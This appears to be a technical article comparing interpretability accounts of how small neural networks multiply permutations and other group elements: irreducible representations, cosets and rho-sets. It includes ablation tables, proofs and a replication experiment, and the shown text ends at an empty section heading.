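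The hidden neurons also divide by irrep, with 119 of the 128 carrying only the standard irrep, 7 carrying only the sign irrep and 2 never firing. The division is the same before and after the ReLU. He and colleagues have since proved, for a related network that squares its inputs, that each neuron settles on one irrep and its complex conjugate. The output weights follow the same division. The sign irrep's subspace contains 99.9 per cent of the variance in the sign neurons' weights, and the standard irrep's subspace contains 93.4 per cent of the variance in the standard neurons' weights. One can therefore list the neurons and weights that serve each irrep, as the localised-circuit reading requires.

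Chughtai and colleagues then looked for the product $\rho(ab)$ in the activations. They projected the activations onto the entries of $\rho(ab)$, taken as functions of $(a,b)$, changed the basis, and recovered the standard irrep's matrices with a mean squared error below $10^{-8}$. This small error is not decisive evidence of how the network computes the product. After the projection, only combinations of those 16 entries remain, so a change of basis can recover the matrices exactly if all 16 directions are present. The logits are weighted sums of the activations, so if the logits contain the standard character, the activations must contain all 16 directions, however the network produced them.

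The ablations need the same care. Guessing uniformly among 120 answers would give a loss of 4.79.

| What they changed | Object | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | $2.38 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Removed the sign character | logits | 0.0006 |
| Removed the standard character | logits | 7.23 |
| Removed the sign irrep's $\rho(ab)$ direction | activations | 0.0009 |
| Removed the standard irrep's $\rho(ab)$ directions | activations | 7.55 |
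| Replaced the neurons with the entries of $\rho(ab)$ | activations | $7.0 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Kept only the 17 irrep directions | output weights | $2.1 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Kept only what lies outside them | output weights | 4.80 |

Removing the standard $\rho(ab)$ directions from the activations has the most dramatic effect, but it is almost the same as removing the standard character from the logits, one layer earlier, so the two losses are close. Neither removal tests how the hidden layer computes $\rho(ab)$. Removing the parts of the activations that depend on $\rho(a)$ alone or $\rho(b)$ alone did not change the loss, as the algorithm predicts.

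The sign irrep only refines the network's predictions. Without it, the loss is several hundred times higher, but the network still gives the correct answer a probability of about 99.9 per cent.

The sign irrep appeared in the logits around step 250 and the standard irrep around step 50,000. Loss on unseen pairs stayed high until about step 87,000 and then fell over the next 33,000 steps. As in modular addition, the general solution had formed well before the network generalised.

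### How ReLU neurons might multiply

For the sign irrep, Chughtai and colleagues did work out the multiplication. Write $s$ and $t$ for the signs of $a$ and $b$, each either 1 or −1. The seven sign neurons compute four different functions between them, and the output weights combine these as

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s+t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-s-t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(t-s) = |s+t| - |s-t| = 2st$$

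which is twice the sign of $ab$. The formula is exact, and it accounts for the measured activations. A single neuron computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s+t) = \tfrac12\,(1 + s + t + st)$$

so its variance should divide equally among a term in $a$, a term in $b$ and a term in the product. Chughtai and colleagues measured 33.3 per cent for each.

The standard neurons are much messier. Terms in $\rho(a)$ explain 39.6 per cent of their variance and terms in $\rho(b)$ another 37.1 per cent. Terms in the product $\rho(ab)$, which this step is meant to compute, explain only 11.3 per cent. The remaining 12.1 per cent is explained by none of these terms.

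The low figure is partly a feature of ReLU itself. Any ReLU can be split as

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \tfrac12 z + \tfrac12 |z|$$

Here $z$ is the sum of a number that depends on $a$ and one that depends on $b$, so the first half contains no products. If $z$ were normally distributed, that half would hold 73 per cent of the variance, close to the 77 per cent that $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ explain in the standard neurons. Products can come only from $|z|$, and $\rho(ab)$ explains 11.3 per cent of the variance, about half of what is left. This share therefore doesn't prove that the algorithm is wrong. But Chughtai and colleagues don't show how the absolute values from 119 neurons combine into the right 64 products.

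Their appendix offers a guess. If $x$ and $y$ can only be −1, 0 or 1, as most of the matrix entries are, four ReLU neurons multiply them exactly:

$$xy = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x-y-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-y-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x+y-1)$$

Each neuron in this formula needs a bias of −1, but the network's hidden layer has no biases. The embeddings also don't seem to contain a constant that could replace the bias, since almost everything in them belongs to the sign and standard irreps. Chughtai and colleagues expected their network to use a more efficient method than multiplying entry by entry, but they did not identify one.

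In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues criticise them for leaving the ReLU computations "as a black box". Stander and colleagues used the same set-up and found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation.

### Seven groups and two architectures

Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven groups. $C_{113}$ and $C_{118}$ are addition modulo 113 and 118. $D_{59}$ and $D_{61}$ consist of the rotations and reflections of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides. $S_5$ and $S_6$ contain all the permutations of five and six objects, and $A_5$ contains the even permutations of five objects. For each group, the researchers trained four networks with one hidden layer and four one-layer transformers, 56 networks in all. The table gives the range over the four random seeds.

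| Group | Elements | Key irreps, hidden-layer network | Key irreps, transformer | Logit variance explained, hidden-layer network | Logit variance explained, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C_{113}$ | 113 | 10–15 | 3–4 | 93–98% | 95–98% |
| $C_{118}$ | 118 | 11–12 | 3–5 | 97–98% | 97–99% |
| $D_{59}$ | 118 | 9–12 | 3–5 | 49–57% | 46–68% |
| $D_{61}$ | 122 | 11–15 | 3–9 | 50–55% | 41–59% |
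| $S_5$ | 120 | 2–4 | 2 | 39–85% | 59–73% |
| $S_6$ | 720 | 3–5 | 1–2 | 35–64% | 45–66% |
| $A_5$ | 60 | 3–4 | 1–3 | 44–51% | 25–63% |

The weight-level findings carried over well. In every group, the key irreps accounted for an average of at least 99 per cent of the embeddings' variance in the hidden-layer networks and at least 94 per cent in the transformers. The share of $\rho(ab)$ in the activations stayed low, with group averages between 8 and 17 per cent.

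The function-level finding carried over much less well. Characters explained nearly all the variance of the logits in networks trained on the two cyclic groups, but only 25 to 85 per cent in those trained on the five non-abelian groups. The main network's 84.8 per cent was the highest figure among all 40 non-abelian runs. Another $S_5$ network of the same design had the same two key irreps, sign and standard, but their characters explained only 59 per cent of the variance of its logits.

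Chughtai and colleagues attribute the unexplained part of the logits to imperfect multiplication. They argue that the output weights can't separate $\rho(ab)$ cleanly from the terms in $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, so some of those terms remain in the logits. This is plausible, but it relies on the step they understood least.

They also tested whether the algorithm's terms are enough by keeping only the $\rho(ab)$ parts of the activations. In networks with one hidden layer, this lowered the average loss on $S_5$ from $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ and raised it on $C_{113}$ from $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ to 0.007, which is still small. But in one transformer trained on $C_{118}$, the loss rose from $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$ to 1.01, so that network evidently relied on something besides the $\rho(ab)$ terms of its key irreps. Removing the $\rho(ab)$ terms raised the loss above that of random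 guessing in all 56 networks.

### Weak and strong universality

Chughtai and colleagues trained these networks to test universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn similar features and circuits when they learn similar tasks. They distinguish two versions of it. In strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in every network trained in a similar way. In weak universality, networks share underlying principles but implement them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

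They accepted the weak version and rejected the strong one, and their case against the strong version is convincing. Of four $S_5$ transformers that differed only in their random seeds, two used the sign and standard irreps, and the other two used the sign and standard-times-sign irreps. The number of key irreps and the order in which networks learned them also varied. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists the probability of each possible choice as an open problem.

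The case for weak universality is less secure, because it assumes that every network runs the same algorithm, including the matrix multiplication. The data show that networks of both kinds concentrate their weights on a few irreps, across seven groups. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Stander and colleagues' results refute the original universality claim. They look for universality in a more abstract algorithm, a template that would fit both the Clock and the Pizza. A broader template fits more networks but predicts less about each one. They tested only modular addition and conjecture that their result extends to other groups.

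If the choice of irreps varies by seed, it makes little sense to speak of a single circuit for multiplying permutations. Someone who analysed only the main $S_5$ network would have found circuits for the sign and standard irreps and no trace of the other four non-trivial ones. Someone who started from a different transformer would have found standard times sign instead, and neither description would have fit the other network. Chughtai and colleagues recommend repeating such analyses on many networks to build up a "periodic table" of possible circuits. This is still not the usual practice. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying training dynamics, criticises most circuit analysis for examining a single model, often at a single point in training.

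More seeds would not remove every ambiguity, since one network can also support several explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The sign neurons of the $S_5$ network compute the same function, because a product of two permutations is odd when exactly one of them is odd. The XOR network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to check every candidate circuit. Many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and most could be interpreted in more than one way. Two different algorithms also passed a standard causal test, in which changing an intermediate value in the algorithm and the matching activations in the network must have the same effect on the output.

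A larger network trained on a richer task may allow fewer rival explanations, but nobody can check every candidate in such a network. A claim to have found a circuit in the $S_5$ network therefore needs evidence that favours that circuit over other mechanisms with the same outputs. Stander and colleagues proposed one such mechanism.

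## Cosets as a rival account of the permutation networks

Stander and colleagues argue that permutation networks work by combining many tests of whether a product belongs to a particular set of permutations. A neuron can perform such a test without multiplying any matrices. They trained 128 networks on $S_5$ with the same design as Chughtai and colleagues, and 100 wider ones on $S_6$. Their main evidence comes from the weights, specifically from the two numbers, $l_i(a)$ and $r_i(b)$, that each hidden neuron adds before the ReLU.

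### One neuron, step by step

As before, $ab$ means "do $b$, then $a$". Suppose we want to know whether $ab$ moves the object in fifth place to first place. The permutation $b$ moves that object to some place, and $a$ moves the object in some place to first place. The answer is yes exactly when these two places are the same.

Stander and colleagues' example neuron compares the two places by adding a number for each. The left number depends only on the place from which $a$ fills first place, and the right number depends only on the place to which $b$ moves the fifth object. The table gives the sum for all 25 combinations.

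| | $b$ moves it to 1st (−4) | to 2nd (−2) | to 3rd (0) | to 4th (2) | to 5th (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ fills first place from 1st (4) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| from 2nd (2) | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| from 3rd (0) | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| from 4th (−2) | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| from 5th (−4) | −8 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The sum is zero on the diagonal, where the two places match, and nowhere else.

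Let $H_1$ and $H_5$ be the subgroups that fix the first and fifth objects, respectively. The left number is constant on each right coset of $H_1$, and the right number is constant on each left coset of $H_5$. The two subgroups are conjugate and share one coset, the 24 permutations that move the fifth object to first place. The neuron tests whether the product is in this coset.

The ReLU spoils the test slightly, because it turns the ten negative sums into zeros. If the neuron fires, the answer is certainly no. If it stays silent, the answer is yes in only 5 of 15 combinations. A second neuron with both signs reversed recovers the lost information, since

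$$\mathrm{ReLU}(l+r) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-l-r) = |l+r|$$

which is zero only when the answer is yes.

The network needs a pair of subgroups because knowing which left coset of a single subgroup, such as $H_5$, contains each factor usually isn't enough to determine which left coset contains the product. In $S_5$ the useful exception is the subgroup of even permutations, since the parities of two permutations determine the parity of their product. Its two cosets give the sign circuit, on which the two teams agree. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two neurons for this circuit.

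### Twenty-five tests identify a permutation

There are 25 questions of this kind, one for each pair of starting place and destination. For any permutation, the answer is yes to exactly five of them, one per object, and those five answers determine the permutation.

The output weights can turn the tests into logits by subtraction. Suppose each test has the two neurons above, and that when they fire they lower the logits of the 24 answers that required a yes. Writing $c(j)$ for the place to which $c$ moves the object in place $j$, the logit of $c$ is

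$$\mathrm{logit}(c) = -\sum_{j=1}^{5} \big|\,l_{c(j)}(a) + r_j(b)\,\big|$$

The right answer scores 0 because it passes all five of its tests. A wrong answer puts at least two objects in the wrong place, and each misplaced object lowers the score by at least 2, so a wrong answer scores −4 or less. The whole scheme uses 50 of the network's 128 neurons.

Stander and colleagues report that the trained output weights use the tests as a code for permutations in almost exactly this way. Neurons that test for the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81, while the average correlation was about zero between neurons whose subgroups were merely conjugate. This is hard to explain if the irrep is the unit of computation, because neurons for conjugate subgroups often carry the same irrep.

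Real networks don't follow this scheme exactly. All of them had at least a few neurons for the subgroups that keep one object in place, but many also used other subgroups, some with only one or two neurons each. One of these other subgroups is the Frobenius group $F_{20}$, a subgroup of $S_5$ with 20 elements and six cosets. Stander and colleagues first noticed the pattern in an $F_{20}$ neuron, when a histogram of its values showed a few sharp spikes.

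### Measuring concentration on cosets

To check the pattern systematically, Stander and colleagues defined the coset concentration of a function $f$ on the group, for a subgroup $H$, as

$$C_H(f) = \frac{\sum_{gH} \mathrm{Var}\big[f|_{gH}\big]}{\mathrm{Var}[f]}$$

The numerator sums the variance of $f$ within each coset, so $C_H(f)$ is zero if $f$ is constant on every coset. If $H$ has $m$ cosets, $C_H(f)/m$ is the share of the variance that remains within them. For five cosets, a value below 1 means that coset membership explains over 80 per cent of the variance, while a list of random numbers would score close to 5. $H$ cannot be the identity alone, because each coset would then have one element and every function would score zero.

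$S_5$ has 156 subgroups and $S_6$ has 1,455, few enough to try every one on every neuron. Over 99.2 per cent of the neurons scored below 1 for some subgroup, and most scored far lower. In the median $S_5$ network, 104 of the 128 neurons scored below $10^{-5}$. The $F_{20}$ neuron scored 2.96 after 100,000 training steps, when the cosets explained about half of its variance. After 130,000 steps, its score was below $10^{-5}$.

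Carrying a single irrep would not by itself make a neuron behave like this. The subspace of the standard irrep has 16 dimensions, but the functions in it that are constant on the left cosets of $H_5$ form a subspace of only four dimensions. A typical function from the whole subspace takes many more than five values. The matrix-multiplication account therefore allows a neuron to vary within cosets, but the trained neurons hardly do, which is the best evidence that Stander and colleagues have.

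Removing neurons gave results consistent with the coset account. Deleting every neuron that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks and reduced it to 99 and 98 per cent in the other two. Deleting every neuron that scored above $10^{-7}$, 42 of them in the median network, still left the median accuracy at 100 per cent, although accuracy collapsed in many networks. The coset neurons are evidently enough to solve the task, but deleting whole neurons doesn't show what a neuron's values mean.

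### Breaking the networks on purpose

Stander and colleagues therefore tested predictions of the coset account by altering the 128 $S_5$ networks. The table gives averages over the networks. The loss from uniform guessing is again 4.79.

| What they changed | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.99% | $1.97 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Swapped the left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reversed the sign of the left input | 0% | 22.39 |
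| Reversed the sign of the right input | 0% | 22.36 |
| Reversed both signs | 100% | $1.97 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Replaced ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | $3.69 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| Added noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 97.8% | 0.0017 |
| Added noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 | 88% | 0.029 |
| Added noise with mean −1 and standard deviation 1 | 98% | 0.0021 |

Each result fits the coset account. Swapping the embeddings mixes up right and left cosets. Reversing one sign prevents matching places from cancelling, while reversing both leaves every zero in place. With the absolute value, each neuron can perform the complete test that otherwise takes two neurons. Noise with a positive mean does more harm than noise with a negative mean because it makes neurons fire when their sum should be zero.

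Most of these results fit matrix multiplication too. Reversing the sign of $\rho(a)$ changes the product to $-\rho(ab)$, which negates the scores, and reversing both signs restores it. Swapping the embeddings is only slightly more informative. If both embeddings stored their matrices in the same coordinates, the swapped network would compute $ba$, which equals $ab$ for 5.8 per cent of pairs in $S_5$. The measured accuracy of 1 per cent rules out shared coordinates, but the matrix algorithm doesn't need them.

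Stander and colleagues put most weight on the lower loss when the absolute value replaces ReLU, which they call a strange property that the matrix account doesn't predict. But the drop follows from another row of their table, in which reversing both signs left the loss the same to three figures. A ReLU is the sum of $\tfrac12 z$ and $\tfrac12|z|$, and reversing both signs reverses only the first term. Since the loss stayed the same, the first terms must nearly cancel in the logits. Replacing ReLU with $|z|$ then removes terms that hardly mattered and doubles the rest, which doubles every logit. If a loss of $1.97 \times 10^{-6}$ came from ten incorrect answers with equally high logits, doubling the logits would lower it to about $3.9 \times 10^{-13}$, almost exactly what Stander and colleagues measured. Any mechanism in which the first terms cancel would show the same drop. Chughtai and colleagues'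 network probably has this property, since they could remove the parts of its activations that depend on $a$ or $b$ alone without changing the loss.

The interventions confirm that the coset account describes the networks correctly, but they are weak evidence against its rival. The concentration of the neurons and the similarity of their output weights are stronger evidence against it.

### Why both accounts predict the same logits

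Chughtai and colleagues found that the logits correlate with characters. Stander and colleagues found this too, and their central argument is that counting cosets produces the same correlation.

Suppose each of the 25 tests output exactly 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the logit of $c$ were the number of tests that $ab$ and $c$ both pass. This logit would equal the number of objects that $ab$ and $c$ move to the same place, which is the standard character of $abc^{-1}$ plus one. It would therefore correlate perfectly with the standard character, even though the network never multiplied two matrices. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version for collections of conjugate subgroups whose coset count involves only one irrep besides the trivial one. The count then correlates with that irrep's character to a degree that depends on its Fourier coefficient.

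In real coset tests, $|l+r|$ can be anything from 2 to 8 when the answer is no, instead of taking a single value. Because of this variation, the standard character would explain only 53 per cent of the variance of the logits in the 50-neuron scheme above. Extra neurons that assign the five values in other orders would even out the variation and raise the share towards 100 per cent. Chughtai and colleagues found that the characters explained 39 to 85 per cent in their hidden-layer networks for $S_5$. They attributed the shortfall to imperfect multiplication, but uneven coset tests could also produce it.

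The function-level evidence therefore cannot distinguish between the accounts. The sparse weights can't either, because a function that is constant on the cosets of $H_5$ has components only in the trivial and standard irreps. A coset network would look sparse in the Fourier transform even if irreps played no part in its computation.

### What Stander and colleagues could not replicate

They could not replicate two parts of the earlier account. Except for the sign irrep, they found no evidence that the embeddings or output weights act as a look-up table for an irrep's matrices, or that the hidden layer multiplies such matrices.

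The first of these failures may be less of a contradiction than it seems. The answers to the 25 tests, written in a 5 by 5 grid with 1 for yes and 0 for no, form the permutation matrix of $ab$, which splits into the trivial and standard irreps. A network that has computed all 25 answers has therefore computed every entry of the standard irrep's matrix, up to a change of coordinates. The same is true of the embeddings, since the places to which $b$ moves each object determine $\rho(b)$. Whether the embeddings appear as a table of matrices or a table of cosets depends on the choice of coordinates. The second failure is a real disagreement, because comparing places with $|l+r|$ is a different computation from carrying out 64 multiplications. Wu and colleagues later proposed an account that combines the two accounts.

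Stander and colleagues also argue that the accounts can't be equivalent, because $S_5$ has 156 subgroups and only seven irreps. $S_{12}$ has over 10 billion subgroups and 77 irreps. Some subgroups also involve several irreps. For example, the 12 permutations in $S_5$ that keep the first three objects in the first three places, in any order, form a subgroup. Apart from a constant, the function that picks out this subgroup has 56 per cent of its weight in the standard irrep and 44 per cent in a five-dimensional one.

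However, each circuit uses only one irrep even when its subgroup involves several, because its values on the cosets make the others cancel. For a subgroup of ten elements, the symmetries of a pentagon, some runs used one five-dimensional irrep and some the other. Stander and colleagues regard the resulting circuits as identical in behaviour, but they have no explanation for why only one irrep survives. This is a weakness in the coset account, because if only cosets mattered, there would be no obvious reason for the network to learn values that isolate an irrep.

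### Two groups with the same characters

The June 2026 replication of modular addition was a calibration step for an experiment on this dispute. The experiment's first version, *Irreducible representations versus cosets*, compared two groups with the same character table. The author then repeated the comparison with 138 random seeds instead of 38, and one conclusion changed.

The dihedral group of order 104 is the group of rotations and reflections of a regular polygon with 52 sides. The dicyclic group of order 104 also has 52 elements that behave like rotations, but applying any of its other 52 elements twice gives a half-turn, whereas applying a reflection twice gives the identity. Both groups have 29 irreps, four of dimension 1 and 25 of dimension 2, and they have the same character table.

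| | Dihedral | Dicyclic |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroups with two elements | 53 | 1 |
| Two-dimensional irreps with real matrices | 25 | 12 |
| Two-dimensional irreps that need complex matrices | 0 | 13 |

The 13 irreps in the last row are called quaternionic. Their characters are real, but no choice of coordinates makes all the entries of their 2 by 2 matrices real.

The author trained one-layer transformers on 40 per cent of each multiplication table and compared the networks from the 105 seeds for which both groups generalised. To look for cosets in the activations, the author first trained a linear classifier on the activations at the final position to predict which coset of a subgroup contained $ab$. The classifier was often perfectly accurate, but on average it did no better for either group than a control classifier given only features built from the network's four or five key irreps. The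 activations therefore held no coset information beyond what the key irreps supply. In a repeat with 31 one-hidden-layer networks per group, a design closer to Stander and colleagues', the difference was again indistinguishable from zero.

This result is weaker evidence against the coset account than it might appear. Stander and colleagues' theory implies that coset neurons carry key irreps, so a network that implemented the coset account perfectly could also show no excess over the control. The classifiers were also tested only on the seven normal subgroups, those with no conjugates other than themselves. Except for the sign circuit, the circuits in $S_5$ depend on subgroups that are not normal, and the dihedral group's 52 reflection subgroups are not normal either.

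The second comparison measured how much more of the logits' variance all the matrix entries of $\rho(abc^{-1})$ explain than the trace alone does. The average gap was 0.063 for the dihedral group and 0.038 for the dicyclic group, a statistically clear difference ($p = 0.0019$), and the dihedral gap was larger on 70 of the 105 seeds. The first version, with 27 matched seeds, had found gaps of 0.074 and 0.055 with a $p$-value of 0.25, and described this as "a real null, not an underpowered one". But the difference between the averages was similar in both versions, 0.019 in the first and 0.025 in the later one, so the first sample was too small to establish the effect.

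The author had expected the two groups to differ in the opposite direction and has no explanation for the gap. It also depends partly on a few dihedral networks with very large gaps, since it remains significant without the five largest but not without the ten largest. The author suggests that the coset account gives no reason to expect a difference between real and quaternionic irreps. But the two groups have very different subgroups, so the gap doesn't clearly favour either account.

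The two groups differed most in how reliably and quickly networks learned them. Networks trained on the dihedral group generalised on 129 of 138 seeds, after about 22,000 steps on average. Those trained on the dicyclic group generalised on 112 seeds, after about 40,000 steps, and 17 of the 26 that failed only memorised the training pairs. The delay may come from the quaternionic irreps, which usually became prominent last in the dicyclic networks' embeddings, a median of 10,500 steps after the real ones. Neither account predicts how long training should take. The delay may also depend on network size, because networks four times as wide learned the two groups at about the same speed, though with only four seeds per group.

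One of Stander and colleagues' theorems suggests a sharper test. A function that is constant on the cosets of $H$ can have a component in an irrep only if the matrices of $H$ all leave some non-zero vector unchanged. In 12 of the 13 quaternionic irreps, only the trivial subgroup satisfies this condition, so a neuron that carries one of those 12 can't be an exact coset neuron. Yet a dicyclic network needs at least one quaternionic irrep, because all the non-quaternionic irreps give the half-turn the same matrix as the identity. Measuring coset concentration in the neurons that carry quaternionic irreps would show whether these networks use only the quaternionic irrep that allows exact cosets or do without exact cosets.

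The experiment did not include that measurement. Its comparisons of finished networks are correlational, so they show what information is present, not what the network uses. The author considered removing the part of the activations that cosets can't express, but the coset directions left nothing to remove in a network only 64 dimensions wide. The work also covers only one pair of groups, and another pair might behave differently.

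### Approximate cosets

Addition modulo a prime has no useful subgroups, so exact cosets cannot explain the networks that learn it. McCracken and colleagues extend the account with approximate cosets. They had expected networks trained on composite moduli to use exact cosets, but often only one of a network's frequencies corresponded to them.

Modulo 12, the wave with frequency 4 repeats every three steps, so it is constant on the cosets of {0, 3, 6, 9}. Modulo 113, the wave with frequency 38 almost repeats every three steps, because 3 × 38 = 114, one more than 113. Numbers three apart therefore get nearly the same value, and a short run of them behaves much like a coset. On this view, a neuron responds to approximate cosets containing $a$ and $b$ to detect one that contains the answer, much as the $S_5$ neurons do with exact cosets.

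Related work has found similar structure in networks trained on dihedral groups. In *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, McCracken, Wei and colleagues report that the values before the ReLU concentrate on exact or approximate cosets. *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication* describes the same pattern in transformers and networks without attention. Each set of neurons narrows the answer down to a class of elements, and the logits combine the results. In *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure*, McCracken, Hilgert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for groups in which every non-identity element has order $p$. These findings are compatible with the June 2026 experiment, which tested whether the activations contain coset information beyond the key irreps,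 not whether individual neurons concentrate on cosets.

The extension makes the coset account broader but harder to test. Almost any single wave is nearly constant on some set of numbers, so a single-frequency neuron will have approximate cosets whether or not they explain what it does. Exact concentration on cosets in $S_5$ is a much stronger finding, because most functions in the standard irrep's subspace lack it.

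## Vector sets that connect cosets with irreducible representations

Wu and colleagues examined more networks of the same design and found that both earlier accounts describe individual neurons correctly but don't explain how the neurons work together. They propose that the weights for each irrep contain a small set of vectors that the group permutes, and that the hidden layer compares every vector in the set with every other. Their evidence comes mainly from the weights. They also turned their explanation into proofs of accuracy for about half of their networks.

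### Vectors that the group permutes

Removing the part of the vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) that every permutation in $S_5$ leaves fixed, as in the construction of the standard irrep, gives (0.8, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2). Doing the same to the other four coordinate vectors gives four more vectors. Each vector's coordinates sum to zero, so all five lie in a four-dimensional space. They have the same length, and any two of them meet at the same angle, about 104 degrees.

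A permutation that moves the first object to third place turns the first of these vectors into the third. The matrices of the standard irrep therefore permute the five vectors. Wu and colleagues use the term rho-set for a finite set of vectors that the matrices of an irrep $\rho$ permute in this way.

The standard irrep of $S_4$ is three-dimensional. Its rho-set consists of four vectors that point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and each of the 24 permutations in $S_4$ acts as a rotation or reflection that maps the tetrahedron onto itself. Wu and colleagues recovered this tetrahedron from the weights of a network trained on $S_4$, and an icosahedron, which has 12 corners, from a network trained on $A_5$.

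Every vector belongs to some rho-set, because its images under all the matrices form a finite set that the matrices permute. But for a typical vector in the standard irrep of $S_5$, that set has 120 members. A small set requires a vector that many permutations leave unchanged. For example, the 24 permutations that keep the first object in place leave the first of the five vectors unchanged, so the set has 120/24 = 5 members. In one of the five-dimensional irreps, the 20 elements of $F_{20}$ leave a vector unchanged, so its set has 120/20 = 6 members.

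### From vectors to weights

Let $v$ and $w$ be two vectors from a rho-set, possibly the same one, and let $q$ be another vector in the same space. Up to scaling, Wu and colleagues found that a neuron's three functions have the form

$$l(a) = v^\top \rho(a)\, q, \qquad r(b) = -\,q^\top \rho(b)\, w, \qquad u(c) = -\,v^\top \rho(c)\, w$$

The example neuron of Stander and colleagues fits this pattern. In the standard irrep, let $v$ be the first of the five vectors, $w$ the fifth and $q$ = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4). Then $l(a)$ and $r(b)$ are the two numbers in the earlier table that the neuron adds. The output weight is −0.8 for answers that move the fifth object to first place and 0.2 for all others. When the neuron fires, it lowers the logits of the answers that its firing rules out and slightly raises the rest.

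A full circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair $(v, w)$, or 25 for the standard irrep, and all of them share the same $q$. In trained networks, several neurons often correspond to the same pair, but their combined strength is about equal across pairs. The sign irrep needs only two neurons. If $s$ and $t$ are the signs of $a$ and $b$, these neurons compute $|s-t|$, which equals $1 - st$, and the output layer's bias (a fixed number for each answer) cancels the 1.

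Wu and colleagues found these formulas by fitting the weights. Each function of a neuron in the standard irrep is a weighted sum of the 16 matrix entries, so they estimated 16 coefficients from the function's 120 values and arranged them in a 4 by 4 matrix. These matrices had approximately rank one, meaning that each was close to the product of a column of four numbers and a row of four. The matrix for the output weights was close to a multiple of the product of the two input matrices. In the networks that fit the account, one of the vectors, $q$, was nearly the same in all the neurons for an irrep. The others fell into tight clusters, whose centres formed a rho-set.

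In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) also use rank-one matrices to construct networks that multiply longer sequences of group elements. Rank one is a weaker property than the one Wu and colleagues mainly claim, though Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues regard the two as essentially equivalent. Rank one guarantees only that a neuron's vectors belong to some rho-set, which could have 120 members and would then need 14,400 neurons for all its pairs. The important finding is that the sets in the trained networks are small.

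### Why the output depends on a single group element

Adding up the neurons for all pairs in a rho-set $\mathcal{B}$ gives the circuit's contribution to the logit of $c$:

$$f(c \mid a,b) = -\sum_{v,w \in \mathcal{B}} v^\top \rho(c)\, w \;\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v^\top\rho(a)\,q - q^\top\rho(b)\,w\big)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ appear inside the ReLU, where they are hard to separate. The rho-set makes it possible to move them outside. Define $v' = \rho(a^{-1})\,v$ and $w' = \rho(b)\,w$. Because the matrices permute $\mathcal{B}$, letting $v$ and $w$ run through the whole set makes $v'$ and $w'$ run through it too, in a different order. The sum over all pairs is therefore the same in the new variables. The matrices also preserve lengths and angles, so $v^\top\rho(a)\,q$ becomes $v'^\top q$, and $q^\top\rho(b)\,w$ becomes $q^\top w'$. Substituting both gives

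$$f(c \mid a,b) = -\sum_{v',w' \in \mathcal{B}} v'^\top \rho(a^{-1}c\,b^{-1})\, w' \;\mathrm{ReLU}\big(q^\top(v' - w')\big)$$

The three group elements now appear only in the combination $a^{-1}cb^{-1}$, which is the identity exactly when $c = ab$. Wu and colleagues call a function with this property bi-equivariant. The margin between the correct answer and the others is therefore the same for all 14,400 input pairs.

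No single neuron is bi-equivariant. The derivation requires that the sum include every pair with equal weight, because reordering would otherwise change the sum, and that $q$ be the same in every neuron.

For addition modulo $p$, $a^{-1}cb^{-1}$ is $c-a-b$, so the textbook sum of cosines is bi-equivariant. But the network in the June 2026 replication of modular addition generalised without being exactly bi-equivariant.

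### Why the right answer scores highest

When $c = ab$, the matrix in the formula is the identity, and each pair contributes $-\,v'^\top w'$ times a number that is never negative. The terms that would lower the score most are those where the two vectors are the same, since $v'^\top w'$ is then largest, but these terms vanish because the ReLU's input is zero. For a wrong answer, the matrix aligns some vectors that differ, and the resulting terms do lower the score.

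This argument is only a heuristic, but for some irreps Wu and colleagues prove that no answer can score higher than the right one. Their proof covers the standard irrep, where the sum simplifies. Write $g$ for $a^{-1}cb^{-1}$ and $q_k$ for the entries of $q$. Then

$$f(c \mid a,b) = \text{constant} - \sum_{k=1}^{5}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(q_{g(k)} - q_k\big) = \text{constant} - \tfrac12\sum_{k=1}^{5}\big|q_{g(k)} - q_k\big|$$

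The second equality holds because a permutation only reorders the entries of $q$. The five differences therefore sum to zero, and the positive ones add up to half the sum of the absolute values. The score is highest when every difference is zero. If the five entries of $q$ are all different, this happens only when $g$ is the identity, so only the right answer gets the highest score. With $q$ = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), the right answer scores 8 and no wrong answer scores more than 6.

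This is the same score as in the coset scheme with 50 neurons, apart from a factor of two and a constant. Here 25 neurons are enough, because the halves that a single ReLU misses cancel when all the tests are added.

The formula also shows why the logits do not fully match the character formula, which was also the case in the coset scheme. The score is a weighted sum of all 16 entries of $\rho(g)$, while the character is the sum of only the four diagonal entries.

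### How the three descriptions of a neuron are related

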